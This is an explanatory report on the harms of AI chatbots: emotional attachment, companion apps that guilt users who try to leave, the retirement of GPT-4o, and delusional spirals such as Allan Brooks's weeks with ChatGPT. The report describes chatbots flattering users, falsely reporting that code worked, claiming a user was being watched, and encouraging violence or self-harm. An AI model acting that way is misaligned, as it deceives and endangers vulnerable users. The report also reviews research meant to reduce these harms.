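OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates from real conversations that about 0.15% of users in a given week, and 0.03% of messages, show possible signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. These signs include an exclusive attachment that comes at the expense of relationships, wellbeing or obligations. OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (February 2026) put the number of weekly users at more than 900 million but gave no new figure for attachment. If the share had stayed at 0.15%, about 1.35 million people a week would have shown possible signs of it.

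The estimate could be wrong in either direction. Detecting anything this rare produces many false alarms. Suppose 10 of 10,000 users rely on ChatGPT emotionally. A system that catches eight of them and wrongly flags only one in 1,000 of everyone else will flag about 18 people, about 10 of them wrongly. OpenAI acknowledges this problem. The system can also miss people. The nurse who no longer rings her sister, for example, may never mention her sister to ChatGPT.

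Even if the true share were several times higher, it would still be far smaller than the share of people who use chatbots for company. Before their trial began, Kirk and colleagues found that 8% of their British participants used AI every week for companionship, social interaction or emotional support. Most people who use AI this way evidently don't show the signs that OpenAI looks for.

OpenAI also reported that a new version of GPT-5 cut unsatisfactory replies to emotionally reliant users by about 80%. That figure measures the chatbot's replies and doesn't show that anyone became less reliant.

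### Goodbyes, questions and guilt

People close TikTok without saying anything, but they often say goodbye to a companion chatbot, which gives the app a chance to reply. In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (2025), Julian De Freitas, whose loneliness experiments compared chatbots with YouTube, and two colleagues studied the replies to 1,200 farewells on six popular companion apps. In roughly four in ten, the app tried to keep the user there, for instance by making them feel guilty, hinting at something they would miss or describing the character grabbing their arm. One app designed for wellbeing did none of this, so companies can avoid it.

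De Freitas and his colleagues then tested such replies in experiments with 3,300 US adults. The most effective ones increased engagement after the goodbye by up to 14 times, though people normally write very little at that point. People stayed because they were curious or annoyed, and enjoyment didn't explain the effect. The same replies also made people feel manipulated and more inclined to stop using the app, so a company that uses them to extend conversations by a few minutes may lose customers.

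Follow-up questions are harder to judge. *When Chatbots Accommodate* (Chu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) analysed about 47,000 messages between people and three chatbots. When users were distressed, Replika kept asking follow-up questions, while GPT-4.1 tended to give advice and asked fewer and fewer questions over four weeks. Chu and colleagues regard questions as useful friction because they can prompt users to think again. But a question also invites another message, so a chatbot that always asks one gives users no natural point to stop. Only 47 of the conversations involved Replika, so its behaviour may vary more than this sample suggests.

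*Harmful Traits of AI Companions* (Knox, Bradford and colleagues, 2025) points out that relationships with chatbots also lack a natural end. A human friend may move away, have a baby or get tired of the subject, but a companion chatbot can carry on indefinitely. Some Replika users have described feeling guilty about leaving theirs alone, and some companions reportedly make this worse by saying they are hurt or afraid when users talk of leaving. The paper is mostly hypotheses, but the trial by Kirk and colleagues makes this one more plausible. Someone who half believes that a chatbot has feelings will find it harder to delete, and after a month with a friendlier chatbot, people in the trial rated AI 11 points higher out of 100 for how conscious it seemed.

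Knox and colleagues mention Tamagotchis, the digital pets of the 1990s, as a gentler precedent. The pets died if children neglected them, which upset the children. Some of the pets later grew up, found a partner and left home.

In the four-week trial, people clearly noticed when the chatbot remembered them, but its memory mostly had no detectable effect on attachment. Memory might still keep people with a product for a practical reason. A woman who has told one chatbot about her divorce, her medication and her difficult son would have to start again with another.

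### When the company changes the model

OpenAI had early warning that people might become attached to GPT-4o. When it released its safety report on the model in August 2024, the company noted that some testers had used language suggesting they were forming connections with the model, according to *OpenAI safety researchers warn of GPT-4o’s emotional impact* (2024).

A year later, OpenAI made GPT-5 the default in ChatGPT and removed GPT-4o from the menu. OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* describes GPT-5 as less sycophantic and better at avoiding unhealthy emotional reliance. Many users hated the change. Some wrote about GPT-4o as a friend or partner who had died, and within days OpenAI restored it for paying customers. The company retired it from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026, after about two weeks' notice. OpenAI said that only 0.1% of users were still choosing GPT-4o each day,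 but given how many people use ChatGPT, that could be hundreds of thousands.

Not all of these people were emotionally dependent. Huiqian Lai analysed 1,482 social media posts from the campaign to save the model in *“Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human”* (2026). Some users were attached to GPT-4o as a companion, while others had built their work around it. Lai found that losing the choice of model helped turn private complaints into a collective protest. A novelist who prefers GPT-4o's dialogue has a reasonable complaint about losing a tool, and it would be unfair to call that addiction. The posts came from people who cared enough to protest, so they can't show how the typical GPT-4o user felt.

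Smaller companies had already caused similar distress. Replika's owners restricted erotic role play in early 2023, and users complained that their chatbot partners had suddenly rejected them. The companion app Soulmate closed later that year. Jaime Banks surveyed its users for *Deletion, departure, death* (2024) and found reactions ranging from indifference to grief. Some users tried to recreate their companions on other apps.

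These episodes leave companies with an awkward problem, because removing a model that encourages unhealthy reliance will probably do the most harm to the people who are most at risk from keeping it.

### How much of social media use is lost self-control?

Researchers have a better estimate of lost self-control for social media than for chatbots. In *Digital Addiction* (2022), the economists Hunt Allcott, Matthew Gentzkow and Lena Song ran an experiment with about 2,000 American smartphone users. They tracked participants' time on Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers, which came to nearly two and a half hours a day.

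To test for habit, the researchers paid some people to use the apps less for three weeks. During that time, they used the apps 56 minutes a day less than the control group. After the payments stopped, the gap was still 19 minutes a day over the next three weeks and 12 minutes a day over the three weeks after that. If use depended only on what people felt like doing each day, it should have returned to normal as soon as the payments ended.

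Allcott, Gentzkow and Song tested for self-control problems by giving some people a tool for setting daily limits on their own use. Someone who uses Instagram as much as she wants to has no reason to set a limit, but people with the tool cut their use by 22 minutes a day, or 16%. The researchers put these results into an economic model and estimated that self-control problems cause 31% of social media use, or about 45 minutes a day for these participants.

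The 31% figure means that the average user would spend about a third less time on the apps if she could stick to her own plans, not that 31% of users are addicts. It depends on the model's assumptions, and the time covers some ordinary web browsing. But it measures behaviour, whereas most of the chatbot evidence comes from asking people about their feelings. Offering the same kind of limits to heavy users of ChatGPT or Character.AI would produce a figure that could be compared with this one.

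Notifications help draw people back to their phones. In *Batching smartphone notifications can improve well-being* (2019), Nicholas Fitz, Kostadin Kushlev and colleagues used software to deliver some people's notifications in three batches a day. These people felt less stressed and more in control of their phones than people who got notifications as usual. Others received no notifications and became more anxious about missing something. General-purpose chatbots mostly wait for the user to start a conversation, but companion apps can send messages first. A message that appears to come from a lonely girlfriend may be harder to ignore than a notification about likes on a post.

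### Nobody else to leave behind

People use social media partly because other people do. Leonardo Bursztyn, Benjamin Handel and colleagues measured this among American college students in *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps* (2023). On average, students wanted $59 to give up TikTok for four weeks while other students stayed on it, and $47 to give up Instagram. But they would have paid $28 to have everyone at their college, including themselves, give up TikTok, and $10 for everyone to give up Instagram. Many used an app they would have preferred not to exist, because being the only one without it was worse.

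A private chatbot doesn't trap people like this, since the nurse can delete ChatGPT without losing touch with anyone. In this respect, chatbots should be easier to give up than social media, and a person can quit without a law or a school-wide agreement. Online groups for people with AI partners may create some peer pressure, but few chatbot users belong to one.

People who meet on Instagram can still phone each other if Instagram closes, but a companion chatbot exists only within its product. Its owner can raise the price, change its personality or shut it down, and the user can't take the relationship elsewhere. She might copy her old conversations into a rival chatbot, as some Soulmate users tried to do, but the replies would come from a different model. Running a downloadable model on her own computer would protect her from such changes, but then no company could correct the model if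 its flattery led her into bad decisions.

Attachment therefore makes sycophancy harder to fix. When OpenAI withdrew its flattering update to GPT-4o in April 2025, people had been using it for only a few days, and reverting it was fairly simple. By February 2026, some users had been confiding in GPT-4o for well over a year.

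## Delusions and self-harm: the severe cases

Some people have become convinced of plainly untrue things over weeks of conversation with a chatbot, and a few have died. Journalists often call such cases "AI psychosis". In psychiatry, a delusion is a belief that stays fixed despite contrary evidence, and psychosis is a broader loss of contact with reality that can also include hallucinations and disordered thinking. Not everyone in the news stories clearly fits either definition. One of the best-documented cases is Allan Brooks, a recruiter from near Toronto, who gave journalists his entire transcript.

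### Three weeks with "Lawrence"

On 6 May 2025, Brooks watched a video about pi with his eight-year-old son, then asked ChatGPT to explain the number. He remarked that mathematics seemed to take a two-dimensional approach to a four-dimensional world, and ChatGPT called this "incredibly insightful". Milton (2026) reports in *Man vs. Machine* that within 36 messages ChatGPT was telling him he had "pierced the veil".

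Brooks had not finished high school and doubted that he had discovered anything. Around midnight he asked whether he sounded delusional. "Not even remotely crazy," ChatGPT replied, and it listed people without formal degrees who had changed the world, such as Leonardo da Vinci. Over the next few days, he and ChatGPT developed a theory that numbers change over time, and ChatGPT named it "chronoarithmics". Brooks named the chatbot Lawrence, after the imaginary butler in an old joke with his friends.

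When he asked for proof, ChatGPT wrote programs that were supposed to break the encryption protecting payments and private messages. The programs made little progress, but ChatGPT reported success anyway. It then urged him to warn the authorities. On 15 May he wrote to the US National Security Agency, the Canadian police and others, and almost nobody answered. ChatGPT said people weren't responding because his findings were too serious, and on 17 May it told him that a security agency was probably watching him. He began peering through his curtains before going out.

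Brooks asked ChatGPT for a reality check more than 50 times in 300 hours of conversation, according to a New York Times analysis of the transcript, reprinted by DT Next as *Chatbots can go into a delusional spiral. Here’s how it happens*. It reassured him every time. When his brother said he seemed manic, ChatGPT wrote him an explanation of why he wasn't. His friends did little to help, because several found the theory exciting and his best friend came to believe it.

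Brooks also consulted Google's Gemini twice. The first time, he asked leading questions, and Gemini replied that if the theory worked, his mind would be "almost unprecedented in human history". On 24 May, after dozens more experts had ignored him, he opened a new chat and described the discovery neutrally, as a hypothetical. Gemini put the chance that it was real at "approaching 0%". He then spent half an hour pasting each chatbot's replies into the other, until ChatGPT replied that it had made everything up. He later told WAER (2026) that the experience had given him suicidal thoughts.

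The Times says Gemini answered well because it was new to the story. When the reporters had Gemini and Anthropic's Claude continue Brooks's existing conversation, both encouraged him much as ChatGPT had. But his first attempt with Gemini suggests that a second chatbot may not help if the question assumes the discovery is real.

Clinicians disagree about what happened to Brooks. Nina Vasan, a Stanford psychiatrist who read hundreds of pages of the chat, saw signs of a manic episode with psychotic features. She thought his cannabis use mattered, while Brooks said he had smoked for decades without such trouble. His therapist did not think he was psychotic or clinically delusional. Brooks abandoned the belief soon after he got a clear answer, which gives the therapist's view some support.

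### What 19 harmed users' conversations contained

*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) draws on conversations collected from 19 people to find out whether other cases looked similar. Some had answered a survey for people harmed by chatbots. Others came through journalists or the Human Line Project, a support group that Brooks helped build. The logs contained 391,562 messages. Where the model was known, most messages were exchanged with GPT-4o. One of the 19 users died by suicide.

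The researchers had a version of Gemini label every message for 28 kinds of content. In a sample they checked, its labels matched the majority view of human raters 77.9% of the time. It labeled 15.5% of users' messages as showing signs of delusional thinking, and 21.2% of the chatbots' messages as claiming or suggesting that the chatbot was sentient.

Moore and colleagues report sycophancy in more than 80% of chatbot messages in one passage and more than 70% in another. Both figures are probably too high by the definition used here, because they include any message that summarised what the user had said, which a good therapist also does. By a narrower measure, 37.5% of chatbot messages gave the user or his ideas grand significance. One told a user that his insight was the kind of thing that becomes "multibillion-dollar IP".

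Two researchers read every message that the software had marked as suicidal or violent, and confirmed 69 as suicidal and 82 as violent. The table below shows how the chatbots responded, and a response could fall into more than one column.

| What the user expressed | Acknowledged the feelings | Discouraged harm or pointed to help | Encouraged or facilitated harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suicidal or self-harm thoughts | 66.2% | 56.4% | 9.9% |
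| Thoughts of violence against others | 59.6% | 16.7% | 33.3% |

One passage in the paper gives 17% for encouraging violence, possibly a mix-up with the 16.7% for discouraging it. Even the lower figure for encouraging violence is alarming. One man believed that an AI company had killed his chatbot girlfriend and wrote that he would find a way to kill its staff. The chatbot suggested trying to bring her back first, then taking revenge with her beside him.

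These logs can show how chatbots do this to people, but not how often. Everyone in the sample reported harm, and the researchers excluded logs without signs of delusion. They also didn't compare these people with heavy users who came to no harm, whose chatbots might have flattered them just as much.

### A loop with two sides

*Technological folie à deux* (Dohnány, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues, 2025) offers the most influential clinical explanation. *Folie à deux*, or "madness of two", is an old psychiatric term for a delusion that two people share and reinforce. In this account, a user voices a suspicion, such as that his colleagues are plotting against him, and the chatbot treats it as reasonable. He becomes surer and writes more confidently. The chatbot bases each reply on the whole conversation, so his confidence makes its next reply more likely to support him.

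The researchers expect some people to be at greater risk. People with psychosis tend to reach firm conclusions from little evidence. Many people with psychiatric diagnoses are also isolated, so they may talk to a chatbot for longer and have fewer friends to contradict it. Two of the researchers, who work in British mental health clinics, had seen similar patterns in patients with emerging psychosis and mania.

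The researchers tested the loop themselves in 300 short conversations, in which one copy of GPT-4o-mini played users with varying degrees of paranoia and another played the chatbot. Each side's paranoia increased the other's. This is weak evidence because no human took part and the researchers had told the chatbot how to behave, sometimes instructing it to be paranoid. They acknowledge that many aspects of their proposal are speculative.

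Mehta and colleagues tested the idea on nearly the same set of real logs. They compared a statistical model in which the user and the chatbot influenced each other with one in which the chatbot merely echoed the user, and the two-way model fitted much better. They also used it to estimate how much a delusional message raised the odds of another, and how fast that effect faded. In the estimates below, each point multiplies the odds by about 2.7.

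| Whose message affected whose | Initial strength | After three turns |
|---|---|---|
| User's on the chatbot's | 5.68 | 0.06 |
| Chatbot's on the user's | 1.25 | 0.1 |
| Chatbot's on its own later messages | 1.25 | 0.55 |
| User's on their own later messages | 1.01 | 0.4 |

The user's influence on the chatbot was strong but brief. The chatbot's influence on the user faded more slowly, though little of either remained after three turns. Each party's messages had a longer-lasting effect on its own later ones. If a chatbot has told someone that he is a genius, the transcript makes it likely to keep saying so. This would also explain why Claude and Gemini encouraged Brooks when they had to continue a conversation that ChatGPT had started.

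Still, Mehta and colleagues could show only that the chatbots' messages helped predict what users wrote next. If a man is sliding into mania over several days, his messages will grow stranger whatever the chatbot writes, and a chatbot that reflects his mood before his own messages fully show it could look like the cause. An experiment could separate the two explanations, but it would require deliberately encouraging people's delusions.

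### Was the illness there first?

Many psychiatrists are sceptical that chatbots cause psychosis. *Rethinking AI Psychosis* (2026) objects to the comparison with *folie à deux*, because in the classic form a psychotic person passes a delusion to a healthy one, and a chatbot can't be psychotic. The latest diagnostic manuals no longer list *folie à deux* as a separate diagnosis. The paper also points out that nobody knows the diagnoses of most people in the reported cases.

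New technology has also long appeared in delusions without necessarily causing them. A paper from 1919 described patients who believed that an "influencing machine" controlled them, and later patients had similar beliefs about radio and television. Someone who would once have had delusions about television may now have them about ChatGPT.

A 300-hour conversation with a chatbot may be a symptom of mania as well as a possible cause of it. Mania often makes people sleep less, talk more and have more ideas, and a chatbot is available at four in the morning, when most people are asleep.

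Individual case reports rarely establish whether a chatbot caused a patient's delusions. Aquilina (2026), in *Digital Echo Chambers*, describes a 13-year-old girl who arrived at a London emergency department with delusions of grandeur and hallucinated voices. Over three months, a chatbot had told her that a boy returned her feelings and had suggested that she had supernatural powers. But she also had a fever, fluctuating confusion and a week of total insomnia, which can be signs of a physical illness. *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot* reports another case, in which the doctors concluded that the chatbot had reinforced the patient's beliefs but was not the main cause.

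Researchers at Aarhus University in Denmark searched the hospital notes of nearly 54,000 psychiatric patients for words such as "chatbot" and "ChatGPT", according to Fortune (2026). In 38 patients, or about 0.07%, chatbot use seemed to have made an illness worse, and the apparent harm most often involved delusions, suicidal thoughts or eating disorders, according to Aarhus University's *New research*.

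The newest evidence comes from a US study, *Characterizing Artificial Intelligence Psychosis in a Large Medical Setting*. Bergson, Vassall and colleagues (2026) searched the records of 215,712 people who had received mental health care at Vanderbilt University Medical Center between December 2022 and April 2026. They found 28 patients (0.013%) whose chatbot use appeared to have worsened psychosis. For 17 of the 28, it was their first psychotic episode.

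Of the 28 people, 25 had previously taken psychiatric medication and 16 had been in a psychiatric hospital. The researchers judged that the chatbot had amplified existing symptoms in 18 cases, and that in only three had it brought on new symptoms in a previously healthy person. In another six, AI had become the subject of the delusion.

Both searches probably missed many cases, because they could find only what a clinician had asked about and written down. Neither can show what would have happened without the chatbot. Bergson and colleagues note that 24 of their 28 cases came after the May 2024 release of GPT-4o, a model known for sycophancy. But by then, far more people were using chatbots, and doctors had begun reading about AI psychosis in the news.

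Neither study found that psychosis as a whole has become more common. Vanderbilt's clinicians began their search after seeing more patients with AI-related delusions, according to Psychiatric News' *AI Psychosis More Common in Patients in Their First Episode* (2026). That increase could mean that chatbots are making more people ill, or that the same number of people are becoming ill but more of their delusions involve AI. *The Parallel Consultation*, a review of how psychiatric patients use chatbots, concludes that existing evidence can't establish that chatbots cause or worsen psychosis.

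That is right about what has been proved, but the case that chatbots can worsen a delusion is much stronger than the case that they create one in a healthy person. Patients' records, the chat logs and the mathematical models of spirals all support the first claim. Making an illness worse is also serious harm. A student with a vague suspicion about her flatmates may keep going to lectures, but if a chatbot helps her turn it into a detailed conspiracy, she may end up in hospital.

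### Half a million people a week?

OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that 0.07% of ChatGPT's users in a given week show possible signs of psychosis or mania, and that 0.15% have conversations with explicit indicators of potential suicidal planning or intent. The Australian Psychological Society calculated that, with 800 million weekly users, this came to about 560,000 and 1.2 million people respectively. OpenAI has since reported 900 million users, and the same percentages of that total would be 630,000 and 1.35 million.

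These numbers are large, but many people are psychotic or suicidal for reasons unrelated to chatbots. In a 2018 review, Berta Moreno-Küstner and colleagues estimated that about 0.4% of people have a psychotic disorder at any one time, several times OpenAI's figure. This doesn't show that ChatGPT is harmless, since many people with such a disorder have no obvious symptoms in a given week or never mention them to a chatbot. OpenAI's figure also includes mania and false alarms from the company's detection system.

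The suicide figures are just as hard to compare. In the US government's National Survey on Drug Use and Health for 2023, about 1.4% of adults said they had made a suicide plan in the past year. OpenAI's 0.15% is a weekly figure, and comparing the two requires knowing how long people spent planning, which neither source gives. If each person who made a plan had been planning for only one week, about 0.03% of adults would have been planning in any given week, far below OpenAI's figure. If each had been planning for six weeks, the weekly share would have been 0.16%, almost the same as OpenAI's.

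Bergson and colleagues' figure of 0.013% is the share of mental health patients whose records describe harm from a chatbot, while OpenAI's estimates are of the share of all users who show symptoms for any reason. The figures therefore measure different things, although Bergson and colleagues say that theirs "converges" with OpenAI's. According to Santa Clara University, former OpenAI safety researcher Steven Adler has warned that AI companies tend to publish figures that reflect well on them. Outsiders would need OpenAI's data to tell whether symptoms become more common after people start using ChatGPT heavily.

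### How social media contributes to self-harm and delusions

The best-known investigation of a death linked to social media is the London inquest into the death of Molly Russell, who died in 2017 at 14. In her last six months she saved, liked or shared about 16,300 posts on Instagram, about 2,100 of which concerned depression, self-harm or suicide. Software had selected some of what she saw without her asking for it. In 2022 the coroner, Andrew Walker, concluded that she had died from an act of self-harm while suffering from depression and "the negative effects of on-line content". He found that this material had contributed to her death "in a more than minimal way".

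As in the chatbot cases, she was already ill, and nobody can know what would have happened without the product. The harm also built up gradually. Ifländer, Plaza-del-Arco and colleagues (2026), in *Affective AI Safety*, argue that no single recommendation in such a feed harms a teenager, so the danger is hard to catch by checking one post at a time. Checking chatbot replies one at a time has the same weakness.

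But the feed could not answer her, whereas a chatbot responds to what a teenager says about herself. If she writes that her family would be better off without her, it can agree, ask what has happened or give her a crisis line number. In 2025 Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who had confided in ChatGPT, died by suicide, and his parents allege in a lawsuit that the chatbot guided him towards his death. Depending on how it replies, a chatbot could well be more dangerous to a teenager in despair than a harmful post, or more useful than anything a feed offers.

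Imitation is a greater danger on social media than in private chats, which other people don't see unless someone publishes them. Florian Arendt, Sebastian Scherr and Daniel Romer surveyed 729 young American adults twice, a month apart, and reported in 2019 that those who had seen self-harm on Instagram were at greater risk of harming themselves later. Their survey can't rule out that vulnerable people come across more of this material, but psychiatrists have long worried about imitation after suicides in the news.

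Delusions can spread through online communities as well. In 2006 the psychologist Vaughan Bell and colleagues studied websites by people who believed that others were controlling their minds. Psychiatrists who read the accounts thought them very likely to be delusional, yet the sites linked to each other and their owners formed a community. People can find agreement with a delusion without a chatbot, and agreement from dozens of real people may be more convincing than a chatbot's.

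However, a community can only form around a belief that several people share. Many people fear surveillance, but nobody else on the internet believed in chronoarithmics, so no online group could have given Brooks arguments for it the way ChatGPT did.

Parents often know as little about what a feed is showing their child as about what the child is discussing with a chatbot. The parents of the 13-year-old in London found thousands of chatbot messages only after they took away her phone. But strangers can respond to a public post on social media, which helped some chatbot users recover. One man, still convinced that he had to rescue his chatbot, recognised himself when he read about Brooks in the newspaper. The reporters had learned of Brooks through a post on Reddit, and by January 2026 he was overseeing an online support group with more than 200 members.

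### When chatbots point people towards help

In the logs of harmed users, chatbots discouraged self-harm or pointed to outside help just over half the time when users expressed suicidal thoughts. Newer models seem to do better. OpenAI worked with more than 170 clinicians on an October 2025 update to GPT-5 and tested the update on more than 1,000 difficult conversations of each kind.

| Difficult test conversations | Earlier GPT-5, replies that met OpenAI's standard | Updated GPT-5 |
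|---|---|---|
| Psychosis, mania and other severe symptoms | 27% | 92% |
| Self-harm and suicide | 77% | 91% |

OpenAI wrote the standard and graded the replies with its own software, but clinicians also found fewer bad replies. In difficult conversations about self-harm, they counted 52% fewer from the updated model than from GPT-4o. They agreed with one another on what a good reply was 71% to 77% of the time. OpenAI also says the new models stayed over 95% reliable in long conversations, which matters because Brooks's trouble built up over weeks.

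These tests measure what the model writes, not how it affects the reader. Moore and colleagues found that many of their participants went through repeated crises while using chatbots, so giving people a phone number may not be enough. The evidence of benefit is better for chatbots built for therapy. Moore and colleagues cite a randomised trial in which one reduced symptoms of depression, anxiety and eating disorders compared with a waiting list. The trial doesn't show that a general-purpose chatbot would do the same, or that the therapy chatbot works as well as a therapist.

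The timing of a chatbot's safety advice also matters. ChatGPT advised Brooks to see a mental health professional and gave him the details of a suicide hotline, but only after the delusion had collapsed and he had told it that the experience had made his mental health "2000x worse".

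## Design changes that fit the differences

Brooks might not have needed a hotline if the chatbot had given him a more honest reply on the first evening. Social media companies can rarely fix a problem that way, because other people write the posts and the platform can only move, label or remove them. A chatbot company can change what the model writes as well as the product around it.

### Training the model to agree less

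Retraining a chatbot to be less affirming directly changes the behavior that plays a part in the possible harms to beliefs, relationships and mental health. The closest equivalent on social media is changing the weights used to rank posts in a feed.

*Simple synthetic data reduces sycophancy in large language models* (2023), an early attempt that used questions with known answers, tested Google's PaLM models. Some of them would endorse an obviously wrong sum if the user did, even when they could identify it as wrong. Extra training on simple, made-up examples stopped this, and worked best when the researchers first removed examples containing claims that the model couldn't judge correctly. This method is practical for arithmetic but harder to apply to something like a quarrel between two brothers, because there is no agreed answer to train on.

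For a newer method, Anthropic looked at how people argue with Claude about relationship advice, for instance by criticising its first assessment or adding a lot of one-sided detail, and made up conversations that followed these patterns. Claude wrote two replies to each, and another copy of Claude graded them against the company's "constitution", a document describing how Claude should behave. This resembles preference training, except that the grades depend on written principles instead of on which reply a user liked. The grader may still share some of the faults of the model it grades.

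Opus 4.7 was sycophantic about relationships half as often as Opus 4.6 on a test that used prefilling, in which a model is given an older model's replies as if they were its own and has to continue the conversation. The new training examples were about relationships, but Opus 4.7 also improved on other kinds of advice. In one conversation, a user asked whether their text messages seemed anxious and clingy. An older model changed its answer when the user objected. Opus 4.7 said the messages weren't clingy, but pointed out that the user had been describing anxious thoughts throughout the conversation.

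### Rewriting the answer or the question

A company can also leave the model unchanged and add a step before or after it. Neither step is borrowed from social media, where a platform would cause an uproar if it rewrote people's posts.

GPT-4o tended to agree with people even without instructions to do so, so Ibrahim and colleagues rewrote their neutral chatbot's answers. After three weeks, people who used the neutral chatbot were slightly more satisfied with their social lives than people who used the sycophantic version, which was instructed to agree. The benefit over an ordinary chatbot, which has no such instructions, is unknown and probably smaller.

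*Ask Don't Tell* (Dubois, Ududec and colleagues, 2026) tested rewriting the user's message instead. The researchers started with 40 debatable questions, such as whether couples with the same mother tongue have stronger bonds. A model then turned each question into ten statements, half agreeing with the idea and half disagreeing. Some were plain assertions, while others began with "I believe" or "I am convinced", or with "The user believes" or "The user is convinced". The researchers sent all 440 questions and statements to GPT-4o, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, ten times each. Two AI graders scored every reply from 0 to 15 for signs of sycophancy such as flattery and avoiding disagreement.

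Replies to questions scored close to zero for sycophancy, and replies to statements scored 24 percentage points higher. Among the statements, those phrased as "I am convinced" drew the most sycophancy and plain assertions drew the least. Dubois and colleagues then tried several ways of reducing sycophancy. The table converts their estimates into odds, so a figure of 2 means a change halved the odds of a reply scoring above any given level.

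| Change | Odds of a more sycophantic reply, divided by |
|---|---|
| The model restates "I believe" as "the user believes", then answers | 1.3 |
| The model gets an instruction not to be sycophantic | 1.9 |
| The model turns the statement into a question, then answers | 2.6 |
| A separate model turns the statement into a question and passes on only the question | 5.4 |

The first row comes from a separate comparison that used only first-person messages. The last method probably worked best because the model that answered received no indication of how sure the user was.

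These are large effects for such an easy change, and users can get some of the benefit by asking a question instead of stating a conclusion. But the experiment used single messages on subjects with no clear answer, so it can't show whether the replies became more accurate. The median score was also only 1 out of 15, so many replies had little sycophancy to remove.

Having the user ask a question doesn't solve the problem of hearing only one side, either. Every post on r/AmITheAsshole asks whether the poster was in the wrong, but chatbots still cleared about half of the posters whom the crowd had blamed. If the man asks "Was I right to tell the family that my brother is a thief?", the chatbot has only his account of the loan.

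Dubois and colleagues warn that rewriting a user's message could subtly alter its meaning, especially when it concerns mental health. If someone writes "I am convinced that I'm a burden to my family", their certainty is a warning sign, and a system that passes on only "Is the user a burden to their family?" omits that sign.

### What the laboratories now measure

AI companies publish a safety report, called a system card, with most major models. In April 2025, OpenAI had no sycophancy test that could influence a launch. By September 2026, Anthropic was reporting separate scores for sycophancy, encouraging a user's delusions and "character drift", the loss of good traits during very long interactions. These scores appear in its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model with different safeguards.

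The scores come from an automated audit in which one AI model plays the user in about 4,100 sessions, based on some 2,100 scenarios, and another judges the transcripts. Mythos 5.1 was less sycophantic overall than Anthropic's earlier models. However, it did worse than its predecessor, Mythos 5, on warmth and on what Anthropic calls "wet blanket" behaviour, meaning an excessively discouraging, dismissive or moralising tone. Similarly, Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 5 was markedly less sycophantic than Sonnet 4.6 but showed slightly more wet-blanket behaviour.

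Two releases aren't enough to establish that reducing sycophancy makes a model unpleasant, because many other things change between models. Many of the scenarios are also deliberately unusual, so the scores are useful mainly for comparing models, not for estimating how often an ordinary user will get a sycophantic reply.

OpenAI's measurements focus on distress. *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports that the October 2025 update led to 65% to 80% fewer replies that fell short of the company's standard. OpenAI also created new tests for emotional reliance and mental health. It said it would make both part of its standard safety testing for future models, according to *AI Craziness Mitigation Efforts*, a blog post that quotes its announcement. Clinicians who read 677 replies to difficult mental health conversations found 39% fewer undesirable replies than from GPT-4o, a smaller improvement.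 The two figures have different older models as baselines, so they don't contradict each other.

Improvements don't always last from one model to the next, and a less sycophantic model doesn't guarantee a less sycophantic product. Anthropic found that Mythos 5 and Fable 5 responded worse in some ways to users who talked about suicide and self-harm, and largely dealt with this by changing the standing instructions in its own app. Another company that builds a companion chatbot on the same model may not use those instructions, and it can add its own. According to the September system card, Mythos 5.1 was more likely than other recent Claude models to follow instructions to state things it had the information to know were false, when the harm seemed low.

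### Labels, warnings and a choice of personality

Social media platforms label advertisements, automated accounts and disputed claims. A similar label telling chatbot users that they are talking to an AI is meant to reduce misplaced trust. It may help someone who thinks a person is typing, but it didn't remedy sycophancy in the advice trials, where flattery changed people's judgement about as much whether they thought it came from a person or an AI.

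A warning that the chatbot may agree too much addresses the problem more directly, but people who saw one still felt about as sure that they were in the right. The simulations by Chandra and colleagues are more encouraging, since users who knew how a sycophantic bot worked rarely spiralled. But those simulated users could calculate exactly how much to discount each reply. Chandra and colleagues point out that Brooks came to suspect his chatbot of flattering him and carried on anyway. So did Eugene Torres, an accountant who came to believe he was trapped in a false universe. The researchers also cite work in which some people who noticed sycophancy became more sceptical, while others thought it acceptable or even desirable.

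A personality setting lets users choose how much a chatbot challenges them, much as some platforms let them choose a chronological feed. When Ibrahim and colleagues gave people such a choice, just over half preferred the sycophantic chatbot, regardless of the order in which they tried them. The researchers conclude that style options are unlikely to be enough without changes to the model. That seems right, though the other participants might well use such a setting. The experiment didn't test defaults. Many people never open a settings menu, so the default personality probably matters more than the alternatives.

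### Breaks, memory, age and other people

OpenAI has added reminders to take a break during long sessions, according to its *Strengthening ChatGPT responses in sensitive conversations*. Video and social media apps had similar reminders first. The reminders address length of use, and a break could also give someone like Brooks time to sleep or hear another opinion. But they don't change what the chatbot will write when he comes back. They would also miss people who have just one personal conversation a day, which was all the French trial required.

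OpenAI has not published evidence that its reminders change how people feel or behave. The best comparison is the experiment in which a tool for setting daily limits reduced smartphone users' social media use by 16%. Those people chose their own limits in advance, whereas chatbot users can dismiss a reminder when it appears, even late at night.

Chatbots and social media feeds both use what they know about a person to decide what to tell or show her, and limiting a chatbot's memory restricts this. Switching memory off should remove the extra agreement that Bhattacharjee and colleagues found when models had a description of the user, but it won't remove sycophancy that builds up within one long chat. It probably won't prevent attachment either, because memory made little detectable difference to attachment in the four-week trial by Kirk and colleagues.

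Context can also make a chatbot more honest. Opus 4.7 could give its useful answer about the clingy messages only because it had access to what the user had said earlier. A company could keep the history and add a "second opinion" button that sends the question to a fresh copy of the model, without the history or the user's preferred answer. This would automate what Brooks did when he described his theory neutrally to Gemini in a new chat. The button would work only if people pressed it, and Brooks took more than two weeks to seek his second opinion.

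Age prediction also comes from social media. Software estimates from an account's activity whether the user is under 18, and the company applies stricter rules if so. OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model follows age-appropriate limits more consistently than GPT-5.6 Sol did. The rules help only if the estimate is right. Suppose 100 of 1,000 users are under 18, and the software identifies 90% of them but misclassifies 10% of adults. It will put 90 teenagers and 90 adults under the stricter rules and miss ten teenagers.

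Age prediction also doesn't make the chatbot less sycophantic for adults. Brooks was an adult, as were the participants in nearly all the trials of advice, loneliness and attachment. Companies can use age prediction to decide who gets a safer chatbot, but they still have to make that chatbot safer.

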